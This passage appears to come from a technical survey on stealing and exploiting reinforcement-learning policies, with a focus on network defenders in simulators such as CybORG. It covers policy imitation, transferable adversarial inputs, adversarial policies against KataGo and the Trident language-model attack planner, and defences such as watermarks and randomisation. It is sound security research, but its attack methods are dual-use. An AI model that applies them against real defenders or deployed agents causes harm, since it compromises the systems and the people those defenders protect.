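Behzadan and Hsu asked how little an attacker needs to record. They used a method called deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which trains a network to estimate the long-term value of each action. Training reduces a weighted sum of four penalties. Two fit the values to the rewards recorded over one step and over ten, and a third keeps the network's weights small. The fourth trains the network to imitate the original policy, and applies unless the recorded action scores higher than every alternative by a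 set margin, 0.8 in this study. If the original policy restored host 2 and the network values restoring at 5.0 and isolating at 4.6, this penalty is 4.6 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 0.4. Training widens the gap until the penalty disappears. The copy then trains further in a replica of the environment.

The resulting network predicts which action the original would take and estimates how bad each action would be. Behzadan and Hsu used those estimates to train the adversary that falsified the targets' readings. They report that the attack became less efficient with fewer observations. When observations were cut from 5,000 to 1,000, the number of false readings per episode rose from 7.1 to 10.6 for the DQN target, but fell from 8.5 to 6.2 for the A2C target, where the attack did almost as much damage as before. All nine attacks came close to the greatest damage possible, so this test reveals little about how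 much a better copy would help an attacker.

Their second attack distinguishes good copies from poor ones. An attacker can use the copy's weights to calculate a small change to the input that makes the copy choose a different action. If the same change also alters the original's action, the attack input has transferred. Behzadan and Hsu counted the transfers in each 500-step episode and averaged the counts over 100 episodes.

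| Target | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO2 (a version of PPO) | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

With 5,000 observations, equivalent to ten full episodes, the attacker could change the target's action on roughly a third of all steps. The copies that produced these figures had not yet reached an optimal policy in training. They were therefore poor by the standard of accuracy extraction, but they still supported an effective attack.

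The table counts successes but not attempts, so a low figure could mean that attack inputs transferred badly or that the copy yielded few of them. It also lacks a comparison with a policy that the attacker trained without any recordings, which matters because attack inputs can transfer between separately trained policies, as Behzadan and Hsu note from earlier work. The rise from 3.3 to 175.1 for the DQN target suggests that the recordings mattered a great deal there. For the A2C target, the first 2,500 observations gave most of the benefit.

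### Does the attacker need the right algorithm?

The two studies seem to disagree on whether the copy must be trained with the same algorithm as its target. Chen and colleagues show that a copy trained with PPO never reached the reward of its target, which was trained with ACER, and they treat matching algorithms as a condition of their theorem. Behzadan and Hsu used one value-based method to copy every target, including two trained with actor-critic methods, and all three attacks worked.

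The theorem itself requires the attacker's search to cover the same set of policies as the target's training. The shape of the network determines that set. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the PPO and ACER networks both had two hidden layers of 64 neurons by default, so a PPO copy could in principle have matched the ACER target exactly. The failure probably came from the way the training searched, and another imitation method might have avoided it.

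The studies also measured different things, and reaching the target's full reward is harder than finding inputs that change its actions. Using the same training algorithm as the target helps even with the easier goal. In Pong, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 attack inputs from each source model, and these fooled targets more often when the same algorithm had trained both source and target. But *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that a match isn't essential for imitation-trained policies. It tested five kinds of imitation learning, and attack inputs transferred from one kind to another.

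Chen and colleagues suggest that a designer could defend against copying by using a new, secret training algorithm. On this evidence, secrecy would make a copy less reliable but would not prevent a useful one. Keeping the network's architecture secret would have the same limited effect. An attacker might learn the architecture from the hardware, which would narrow the search, but neither study depended on knowing it.

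### Watermarks

Owners sometimes mark a policy so they can later prove that someone stole it. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) proposed training a policy to respond in a fixed way to a sequence of states that never occurs in normal use. The owner presents the sequence to a suspect policy and checks for those responses.

Chen and colleagues built this kind of watermark, with five unusual trigger states, into Cart-Pole policies and then copied the policies by imitation. The copies earned the same reward as the originals in the normal task but behaved quite differently in the watermark test. This held for all three algorithms they tried. The copies did not learn the watermark because the originals never meet the trigger states during the normal task, so the recordings contain no examples of how they respond to them.

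The lost watermark also matters to an attacker, because it shows that a copy can match the original almost perfectly in ordinary states and still differ from it in unusual ones. An intruder tends to push a network into unusual states, with combinations of alerts that the defender rarely encounters. A plan that works against the copy in those states may fail against the original. Sajid and colleagues needed extra knowledge about the target's training to remove this difference.

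*FLARE* (2023) identifies copied policies by a fingerprint rather than a watermark that relies on special trigger states. It criticises the earlier watermarks because checking them requires a separate environment and because a policy may lose them while it learns a complex task. The fingerprint is a single alteration to the inputs that should mislead the original policy and its copies but not policies trained independently. Like a transferred attack, it depends on copies sharing the original's weaknesses.

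For robots, an owner may only be able to see what the machine does. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) presents a watermark that can be detected in data recorded from a distance. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a method that hides a secret pattern in the random numbers a policy uses to generate its actions, then checks for that pattern in the commands that reach the robot. The method is meant to catch a service that secretly reuses the owner's running system. A copy trained by imitation would draw its own random numbers, so it would probably not carry the pattern.

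None of this does much to protect a network defender. A watermark helps an owner win a dispute over a policy that someone else is using or selling, but an intruder practises against a copy in private, where the owner can't test it.

### What a network intruder would lack

A Cart-Pole policy is unusually easy to copy. The state consists of four numbers, which describe the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. A competent policy keeps the pole nearly upright, so it keeps returning to similar states, and a short recording covers most of its behavior.

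Most of a network defender's steps are quiet, so a recording may contain few examples of how it responds to alerts. Suppose that a pattern with two simultaneous alerts occurs once in 1,000 steps. A recording of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of missing it. A recording of 5,000 steps has about five examples. If the defender responds to the pattern by restoring a host with probability 0.7, an estimate of that probability from five examples has a standard error of about 0.2. Larger networks have far more patterns, and many would never appear in the recording.

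Quiet steps can also make a bad copy look accurate, since a program that always monitors will agree with the defender most of the time. A meaningful test of fidelity has to measure agreement separately on the steps where the defender responds.

In both studies, the attacker also has a clear view of the state. An intruder can get such a view by tapping the defender's alert feed. If the defender makes one decision per second, the intruder would collect 5,000 pairs in under an hour and a half. Without a tap, the intruder has to provoke responses to learn anything. If each provocation carries a 1% risk of discovery, the chance of collecting 1,000 responses unnoticed is about 4 in 100,000.

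Chen and colleagues suggest that when part of the state is hidden, the attacker can use only the visible part. A copy trained this way can make badly wrong predictions. Suppose the defender restores host 2 with probability 0.9 when it sees an alert there and 0.05 when it doesn't, and that alerts are present half the time. An intruder who can't see alerts records a restore on 47.5% of steps. A copy trained on that record matches the average restore rate, but it predicts that any foothold will survive three steps about 14% of the time. In fact, a foothold that raises an alert at every step survives 0.1% of the time, and one that raises none survives 86% of the time.

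The intruder can partly fix this by also recording their own actions. If a noisy tool causes the alerts and a quiet one doesn't, a model that takes the choice of tool as an input will learn that the quiet tool is much safer. Such a model predicts how the network reacts to the intruder, which is enough for some plans. Unlike a copy of the policy, though, it can't predict responses to alerts that other users cause, may fail when the number of users changes, and doesn't let the intruder calculate which false alert would mislead the defender.

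The reward is also hidden, but an intruder could guess it from typical published values, and a rough guess would be enough for many purposes. Behzadan and Hsu relied on exact rewards to estimate which action would be worst for the target, and did not test how errors in those rewards would affect their attack.

Finally, both methods let the copy train in the target's environment. Anyone can download CybORG, so an attacker can train a copy there if the defender was also trained and used in it. For a company's own network, the attacker would have to build a simulator from whatever part of the network they had mapped.

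### Learning from a partial view

A defender that can't see everything usually does better if it remembers earlier observations. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) found that programs attacking simulated networks benefit greatly from such memory. If the same is true of a defender, an attacker has to copy its responses to whole histories of alerts, and there are many more possible histories than single observations.

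Memory can also mislead an imitator. Consecutive actions are often alike, so a program given the demonstrator's history can learn to repeat the demonstrator's last action instead of reacting to events. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) tests this on six simulated robots. The demonstrators had learned with full information, while the imitators received only joint positions and no speeds, much as an intruder sees less than the defender. The results show that more history doesn't reliably make up for a restricted view. On one running robot, adding earlier observations raised the imitator's average score from −38 to 820, but on the other five the gain was smaller or absent. On a four-legged robot, a recurrent network, which is built to use history, scored −311, while an imitator with no history scored 1,300.

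The nearest study in network defence, *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, reverses the roles by training a defender in CAGE 2 to work out what the attacker has just done. One network takes the defender's action and its observations before and after a step, and summarises in a short code the change that the defender's action doesn't explain. A second network must predict the new observation from that code, which forces the code to describe the attacker's unseen action. This stage needs no record of the attacker's real actions. Another network then translates the codes into named actions and their targets, such as an exploit on a particular host. It has to be trained on examples with the correct answers, which the researchers altered the simulator to supply.

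They report high accuracy, even against an attacker that switches strategy partway through. An intruder could use the same approach to interpret a defender, but a real network doesn't label the defender's actions. Without a simulator of the same network to supply the labels, the intruder wouldn't know which action each code stood for. The method also identifies actions only after they have taken effect, while the intruder would need to predict them in order to plan. The intruder could use the identified actions as training data for ordinary imitation, but any identification errors would carry over into the copied policy. The attackers in CAGE 2 also follow scripts, so they are probably easier to infer than a learned defender that draws its actions at random.

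### How far the early results have held

Later research supports the central finding that an attacker can build a useful stand-in for a policy from its behaviour alone, and extends it to harder tasks than Cart-Pole. It has done less to relax the assumption that the attacker can see or choose the policy's inputs.

Some newer attacks choose the inputs. This can be easy with image classifiers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes one attack that succeeded with random images, given careful selection of the queries. A policy is harder to copy this way, because the attacker may not know which states the policy normally receives. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an attack called Stealthy Imitation addresses this by repeatedly comparing the copy with the original and shifting its queries towards the original's usual states.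 An intruder on a network can't submit arbitrary alert patterns to the defender and see its responses, so choosing inputs helps only an attacker who already has a runnable copy of the policy or access to the machine that runs it.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack prepared using only existing recordings of a robot behaving safely, without querying its controller. From these recordings, the attacker infers the safety limits that the controller respects, a model of how the robot moves, and a stand-in for the controller. The attacker then searches for false readings that would make the stand-in break a limit, and applies them to the real robot. This is closer to an intruder's position than the Cart-Pole attacks are, because the target can't observe the preparation. The attacker still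 needs recordings of what the controller observed and the ability to falsify its readings later.

No published study appears to have copied a network defender's policy from what an intruder can see. The early results are a reasonable guide to what an attacker with a tapped alert feed and a good simulator could do, although such an attacker would need more data than Cart-Pole required. They are of very little use for judging what an attacker with only a few footholds could do.

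But an attacker may not need a complete copy. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), a study of two-player competitive games, the imitation only has to predict the opponent's next action. The attacker's policy receives that prediction as an extra input while it trains against the real opponent, whose policy stays fixed.

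## Training an attacker against a frozen defender

An attacker who can play a fixed opponent as often as they like can use reinforcement learning, the same method that trained the opponent, to find a counter-policy by trial and error. They don't have to predict the opponent's actions explicitly. Researchers call the resulting attacker an adversarial policy. It may be poor at the game by ordinary standards and still beat a very good opponent.

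### Simulated sports

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked published policies that controlled humanoid robots in a physics simulator. The policies had learned games such as sumo and football penalties by playing against old versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. The blocker received a positive reward at the end of each episode it won and a negative one otherwise. It had no access to the runner's action probabilities, so it learned their effects by playing. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the target policies, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

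The new blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a constant value. The runner then won 99% of episodes against the adversarial blocker, while the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The runner had therefore been losing to the adversarial blocker because of what it observed, rather than because it was physically blocked.

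Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the adversarial policies won. Opponents that moved at random or not at all were also unlike anything the runner had trained against, yet they won less than 1% of episodes in this game and in sumo. Random opponents even caused activity in the targets' neural networks that was almost as unusual as what the adversarial policies caused. Training found the few unfamiliar situations that did the targets a great deal of harm.

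The method had limits. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against two separately trained targets the attacker won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a target is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent controls 24 of the numbers the target observes, and a four-legged one controls 15. The two bodies differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that this difference is the cause. If the explanation is right, a network intruder should be better able to mislead the defender with each additional host on which they can cause or avoid alerts.

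### Why training leaves gaps

Training judges a defender by its average result against the attackers it trains with. If the attacker follows μ, the defender's average loss per episode is

$$L(\pi,\mu) = \sum_{s} d_{\pi,\mu}(s)\,\ell_\pi(s)$$

where d is the average number of times situation s occurs in an episode and ℓ is the average loss from the defender's response to it. Suppose that some combination of alerts occurs once in 100,000 training episodes and that the defender's poor response to it costs 100 points. This adds only 0.001 points to the average loss, while a single unnecessary restore costs 1.1 under the rewards used earlier. Training therefore has almost no reason to improve the response. If a new attacker can bring about the same combination once per episode, the defender loses 100 points each time.

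A neural network also produces outputs for situations that never occurred in its training. Its training never corrected those outputs, which are a by-product of fitting the situations that did occur. Training the attacker raises d wherever ℓ is large, which steers play towards the situations where the defender responds worst.

Even a highly skilled defender can have very large gaps of this kind. The evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones.

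### Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network suggests moves, and a search then examines how play might continue. The number of positions the search examines for each move, called visits, largely determines KataGo's strength.

The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

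They repeated the training against the protected version and found a different weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was in danger. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
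|---|---|---|
| None (with the passing rule) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo resist the attack, but at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness rather than a better way to play. This attack took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, over 100 times as much as the first attack.

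Two kinds of access made the training practical. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, without reading its weights, and used it to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. It could also play older versions of KataGo, because the developers had published versions from throughout its training. The attacker started against weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, since an attacker that loses every game has little to learn from. An owner who releases only the final version of a defender prevents attackers from training this way, although they may find another way to start.

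### What a view of the defender's internals adds

A black-box attacker learns only from what happens in the game, while a white-box attacker also sees the target's internal calculations. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues compared the two in a simulated football game where each side controls 11 players. They trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each, froze them, and trained four kinds of attacker against them for another 50 million.

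The black-box attacker saw only the pitch. Three white-box attackers also saw information from inside the target. The first saw the target's probability for each action and its estimate of how well it was doing, the second saw the activations in the last layer before those outputs, and the third saw all of this. All three learned faster than the black-box attacker and reached higher final scores. The two that saw the activations did best, and after 5 million steps they matched what the black-box attacker achieved after 50 million. The white-box attackers' advantage over the black-box attacker is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 for the one that didn't see the activations and p ≤ 0.00002 for the other two).

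Part of the advantage came from seeing the target's action probabilities before either side acted. Casper and colleagues had trained the targets to play fairly predictably, so these probabilities often nearly revealed the next action. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of knowing a policy from the value of knowing its next move. The probabilities of a defender that chose its actions more randomly would reveal less about its next move.

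The target's estimate of its own prospects should also help. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the attacker can reverse the estimate's sign to judge its own position. But the estimate may be least reliable where the target is most vulnerable. For example, KataGo's estimate still favored a win when its ring of stones was about to be captured.

In the football game, the attacker could calculate the target's internal activity at every step because both teams saw the same pitch. An intruder with stolen weights can't do this during a live intrusion without also seeing the defender's current alerts. They can still run the stolen policy in a simulator, where they can see every alert, but an attacker that learned to rely on the defender's internal activity would lose that input on the real network.

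The benefit was smaller in a second experiment, in which attackers altered the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, to make it produce toxic text. White-box attackers learned faster than black-box attackers, but both did about equally well by the end. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks favour defenders overall, because a policy's owner always has access to its internals and an attacker usually doesn't. The owner can use them to look for weaknesses before deployment. Training for even 5 million steps against a live defender that acts once per second would take 58 days.

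### Attackers trained against network defenders

*The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis by Meijer (2024), applied the black-box method to network defence. Meijer trained a defender in the CybORG simulator, then froze its policy and trained an attacker against it. The defender did well against the simulator's scripted attackers, but its ability to protect the main server fell by over 40% against the trained attacker.

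Masukawa and colleagues extended this to published defender designs with Trident, which trains a language model to plan attacks. The planner reads a summary of an earlier attack and proposes a complete strategy. A second language model, which doesn't change during training, turns the strategy into a program that modifies the simulator's standard attacker. The program runs for a whole episode against the frozen defender. Training compares eight strategies at a time and makes the planner more likely to produce strategies like those that scored best.

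They tested Trident against four defenders in CAGE 4 and one in CyberWheel, and compared it with several other attackers. The default attacker follows a script. The untrained planner is Trident's language model before training. The plain reinforcement learning attacker uses PPO to choose one action at a time, without a language model. The table gives the defender's average score per episode, so a lower number means a more damaging attack.

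| Defender | Default attacker | Untrained planner | Plain reinforcement learning | Trident | Fall from default to Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN (CAGE 4) | −202 | −499 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| HMARL3 (CAGE 4) | −133 | −598 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| HMARL4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −1,701 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL (CAGE 4) | −171 | −436 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | 2,108 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

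GNN represents the network as a graph, the two HMARL defenders divide the work into subtasks, and MARL trains five defenders that each observe only their own part of the network. Trident worsened the four CAGE 4 scores by an average of 628%, compared with 36% for the plain reinforcement learning attacker.

### Why the percentages mislead

Each percentage is the extra loss divided by the defender's loss to the default attacker. HMARL3 lost an extra 717 points and HMARL4 an extra 1,301, but HMARL3's percentage is almost four times as large because its loss to the default attacker was much smaller. Doing better against the default attacker therefore raises a defender's percentage if its loss to Trident stays the same. If GNN had lost only 20 points to the default attacker and the same 2,084 to Trident, its degradation would have been over 10,000%.

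Adding up the points lost by all four CAGE 4 defenders gives a more stable comparison. Together they lost 1,447 points per episode to the default attacker and 6,892 to Trident, an increase of 376%.

Judged by its average of 36%, the plain reinforcement learning attacker seems more harmful than the default attacker, but the four defenders together lost only 1,160 points to it, about 20% less than they lost to the default attacker. The two measures differ because of HMARL4, which lost 315 points to this attacker and 941 to the default one.

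A best response to HMARL4 would do at least as much harm as the default attacker, so this training run fell far short of finding one. The result therefore doesn't show that HMARL4 resists trained attackers, and anyone who had tested it only with this attacker would have badly underestimated how exploitable it was.

The plain attacker had 4 million simulator steps for each defender, while Trident used 1.2 million in CAGE 4, so training time doesn't explain the gap. But Trident's language models already contained general knowledge, and its programs adjusted a working attacker, whereas the plain attacker had to learn which actions made sense on which hosts, and many of the combinations it could choose were invalid. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning needs a language model to find such weaknesses.

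In CyberWheel, the plain attacker did slightly more damage than Trident. The defender scored −66 against the plain attacker and 36 against Trident, a gap of about 2% of the 4,575 points it earned against the default attacker. Both attackers removed almost all of that reward. The percentages can't be compared with those from CAGE 4, where scores start below zero and can keep falling.

CyberWheel also rewards the defender for luring attackers into decoys, so the defender's high starting score partly reflects a default attacker that falls for them. An attacker that only learned to avoid decoys would lower that score without harming a real server. Masukawa and colleagues do provide some evidence of real damage. Their attackers were rewarded for progress such as gaining higher privileges and penalised for contact with decoys, and the attackers' scores tended to rise as the defender's score fell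 (a rank correlation of −0.73). When they removed the decoy penalty, both scores rose together, because the attacker was rewarded for attacking decoys and the defender for deceiving it.

### How much depends on rehearsal

All of these attackers except the untrained planner trained against the same policy they later faced. Gleave and colleagues assume their attacker has "unlimited black-box access" to the target's actions. They justify using a frozen target by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. This practice also gives an attacker a fixed policy to train against.

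Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each defender and evaluated it on randomised episodes it hadn't trained on, which shows the attacks weren't tied to one network layout. However, each planner faced the same defender in training and evaluation.

Trident's training in CAGE 4 took 2,400 complete episodes per defender. If each episode were a live intrusion with a one in a thousand risk of being permanently locked out, the attacker would have a 9% chance of completing them all. Training like this therefore requires a copy of the defender that the attacker can run.

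The untrained planner gives a rough idea of what an attacker can do without this practice. Across the four CAGE 4 defenders, it caused about a third of the extra loss that Trident caused. The share was around 16% for GNN and MARL but about 60% for the two HMARL defenders, so practice mattered far more against GNN and MARL. The estimate is rough because the untrained planner still had a summary of an earlier attack on a learned defender, and because its averages leave out programs that failed to run, while Trident's include them. Masukawa and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an untrained planner, which averaged 49% on CAGE 4 compared with 183% for the smaller model. This result is a poor guide to what current models could do without practice, because they had developed their instructions around the smaller model and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

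### Rehearsing on an imperfect copy

An attacker without access to the real policy could train against a copy made by imitation. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this approach for attacks that falsify a target's inputs. A counter-policy trained this way may learn to exploit mistakes that exist only in the copy.

Suppose a defender restores each of ten suspicious hosts with probability 0.7, and the copy estimates each probability from 20 recorded examples. The standard error is about 0.10, so the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be around 0.54. An attacker trained on the copy will favour that host and expect a foothold there to survive three steps about 10% of the time. The real figure is below 3% on every host. Longer training on the copy doesn't help, because it only makes the attacker better at exploiting the error. Live probes could correct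 the estimate, but it would take about 86 probes to tell 0.54 from 0.7 with odds of 100 to 1.

The Go experiments measured how much a wrong model of the target can weaken an attack. When KataGo searched just eight positions per move, the passing attack won 88% of games if the attacker predicted KataGo's replies exactly, but only 15% if it assumed that KataGo didn't search at all. The attacker's trained network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from its predictions. The ring attack worked about equally well with the same wrong assumption, at least when KataGo searched no more than 128 positions per move. An attacker can still exploit a weakness that appears in many positions despite prediction errors that would undermine a more delicate attack.

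Wang and colleagues also tried the ring attack, without further training, on two other superhuman Go programs. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these few wins are notable for a program that loses to amateurs, but the attack was far less effective than against KataGo. In these games, the attacker still predicted its opponent's moves as if the opponent were KataGo.

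One member of the team, an expert player, did much better than the automated attacker after studying its games and learning the ring strategy without computer assistance. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that other people ran on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other players later used the strategy against several more programs. These programs therefore had the same weakness, and the automated attacker had failed to exploit it reliably because it couldn't adapt to their moves. The expert had no access to the targets' networks and didn't need many practice games.

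This limits the protection that secrecy gives. Keeping a policy secret stops an attacker from rehearsing against it, but the attacker can still practise on a public defender with similar training and look for a strategy that works on both. Go favours this kind of transfer, though, because every program plays by the same rules on the same board, whereas network defenders can differ in what they observe, which actions they can take and what they are protecting.

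In Go and the simulated sports, attacks don't always transfer between related targets. An attack on the newest KataGo worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. In sumo, separately trained wrestlers differed widely in how often they lost.

In the Trident results, the untrained planner did more harm than the default attacker to all five network defenders. This is weak evidence that the defenders share some weaknesses, perhaps because their designers trained them against similar scripted attackers. Masukawa and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would take the attacker that Trident trained against each of the four CAGE 4 defenders and run it against the other three.

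## Randomising and masking behaviour so that it is harder to learn from

An attacker without the policy's files has to learn from its behaviour, which a designer can make less informative. A fixed response time hides how long a decision took, but not the decision itself. To make its decisions harder to learn from, the defender can vary them at random or choose responses that suggest the wrong goal. Both methods make the defender perform somewhat worse, so the designer has to weigh the lost performance against how much less the attacker learns.

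### Random choice among nearly equal actions

A trained defender often has several actions of almost the same value. Constrained randomisation makes it choose at random among the actions whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the best, which the designer sets. Suppose the alert bits are 0100, and the defender estimates the value of restoring host 2 at 10, isolating it at 9.5 and monitoring at 4. With a tolerance of 1, restoring and isolating qualify and monitoring doesn't. Choosing between the two with equal probability loses 0.25 points on average.

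Behzadan and Hsu proposed this method in 2019 as an untested idea for future work. They describe choosing random actions while keeping total regret, the return lost compared with the best choices, below a maximum. But their printed algorithm admits an action if its value falls short of the best by the maximum or more, so a defender that implemented it would rule out small mistakes and allow large ones. In the example, it would choose between restoring (10) and monitoring (4) and lose 3 points on average. The inequality sign is probably a misprint. Piazza and Behzadan (2021) state the condition correctly in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*.

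### What the randomness can cost

A small loss per decision can add up over an episode. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V*(s) be the highest of these values. A randomised policy f uses only actions whose value is within the tolerance ρ of V*(s). Let D be the most that f can lose, compared with optimal play, from any starting state. The first action gives up at most ρ. From the next state onwards the policy loses at most D again, which the discount factor γ reduces to γD. Therefore

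$$D \le \rho + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, the defender could lose up to 100 points. To keep the total loss below 1, the designer would have to set the tolerance below 0.01.

A defender can come close to this limit. Under the rewards used earlier, restoring a clean host scores 1.1 points less than monitoring and makes no other difference. A tolerance of 1.2 would therefore allow a needless restore at every quiet step. A defender that did this would lose 110 points, which is within the limit of 120.

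The bound assumes exact values, but a trained network only estimates them. If each estimate may be wrong by up to ε, an action that seems to be within the tolerance may be worse than the best by up to ρ + 2ε, and the bound grows to (ρ + 2ε)/(1 − γ). The errors are likely to be largest for rare combinations of alerts, which an attacker may deliberately cause. The values are also specific to the attackers used in training. Isolating and restoring may be equally good against a scripted intruder, while a new intruder may do much more damage after one than after the other. Some defenders lack these estimates. PPO, for example, normally learns how good a situation is but not how good each action is, so the designer would have to train another network.

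The defender also randomises only when the choice hardly matters, so an intruder can still predict its most important decisions. If restoring is worth 10 and every other action at most 4, the defender with a tolerance of 1 restores every time.

### Tests against imitators

In Piazza and Behzadan's method, the program takes the best action with a set probability and otherwise picks at random from the other actions that qualify. In one variant, an action qualifies if its expected value is no more than a set tolerance below the value the program expected one step earlier. In Cart-Pole, with a tolerance of 0.02, this variant changed 279 of the 2,000 actions in ten episodes. With a tolerance of 0.1 it changed 946, and the pole still stayed up for the full 200 steps in every episode. Another variant changed 430 actions, but its ten episodes lasted 1,938 steps out of a possible 2,000, so randomising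 can reduce performance.

They then trained imitators on the randomised behaviour, using the same method as the 2019 attacks, in Cart-Pole and the video games Breakout and Space Invaders. The imitators generally scored lower than a control imitator early in training. Randomising delays imitation but does not prevent it, because this method lets the imitator keep training in the environment.

Their estimate of the attacker's effort also suggests that the protection is modest. If the defender takes its best action with probability 0.5, an observer who could return to the same state at will would need two observations on average to see that action once. Halving the probability to 0.25 would only raise the average to four.

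Both measures concern accuracy. A network intruder needs fidelity, and a faithful copy of the policy includes its random choices. If the defender restores half the time and isolates half the time, a copy that does the same is a good copy, even though it can't predict the next action.

### What a patient observer still learns

When a defender randomises its responses, an intruder can't know which one will come next, however long they watch. But after seeing enough responses to the same alert pattern, the intruder can estimate the probability of each, and those probabilities are what they need to plan against a defender whose policy is frozen.

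Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy that slows this learning most while still reaching its target. Their measure is based on Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For an event with probability p observed n times, the information about p is

$$I = \frac{n}{p(1-p)}$$

and the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√I. A hundred observations give 400 units when p is 0.5 and about 2,100 when p is 0.95, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.022. A policy can therefore give an observer less information by making its choices closer to even, or by entering revealing situations less often. For one class of problems, Karabag and colleagues show that the observer's estimation error is inversely proportional to the expected total information.

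By this measure, if a defender goes from choosing one response 95% of the time to choosing it half the time, an observer needs about five times as many responses for the same precision. This could hinder an intruder who risks discovery with each probe, but it does little to hinder one who can tap the alert feed for hours.

### One random choice for a whole episode

A defender can also choose a policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it throughout. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) do this in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, using several policies trained together. An observer who pools the recordings and copies the average response in each state gets a mixture that none of the policies follows.

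The mixture can perform badly. For example, suppose two policies start in the middle of a row of eleven cells with an exit at each end. One always walks left and the other always walks right, so each leaves after five steps. The averaged copy moves left or right with equal probability in every cell, so it often reverses direction and needs 25 steps on average.

Zhan and colleagues train for this effect directly. Their objective rewards the group for doing the task well and penalises it for what the averaged copy would earn:

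$$J = R_{\text{group}} - \beta\, R_{\text{copy}}$$

where R is the expected return and β sets how much the designer cares about spoiling the copy. They tested two policies on a 10 × 10 grid in which each step towards a goal costs one point. An optimal policy scores −9 on average. With β = 0.6, the pair scored −15.27, and a copy trained on a million recorded steps scored −45.18. More data would not have helped, because the copy had learned the average response correctly.

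The pair is inefficient, taking about 70% more steps than necessary. It also protects only against an observer who looks at one state at a time. In the row of cells, an observer who remembers the first step knows which policy is in use for the rest of the episode. Zhan and colleagues trained only against copies without memory and left out imitation methods that practise in the environment, such as the one used in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*. An intruder who keeps a record of each intrusion could use Bayes' rule to identify the policy in use, as with the two candidate defenders earlier. The method is therefore better at stopping someone from using a stolen policy than at stopping an intruder from predicting the defender's policy.

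### Inferring the goal behind the actions

An observer can try to infer the goal behind a policy instead of copying the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a goal that would explain a record of actions. An intruder who sees the defender restore host 2 on the slightest evidence but ignore weak alerts on host 3 might conclude that host 2 is more valuable. A correctly inferred goal can be more useful than a copy because it also predicts responses to situations not in the record.

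The most detailed work on hiding a goal concerns cognitive radars, which adapt their signals to the targets they track. A target that knows what the radar is trying to achieve can interfere with it more effectively. In *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021) assume that the target uses revealed preference, a test from economics of whether a series of purchases could come from a shopper with consistent preferences.

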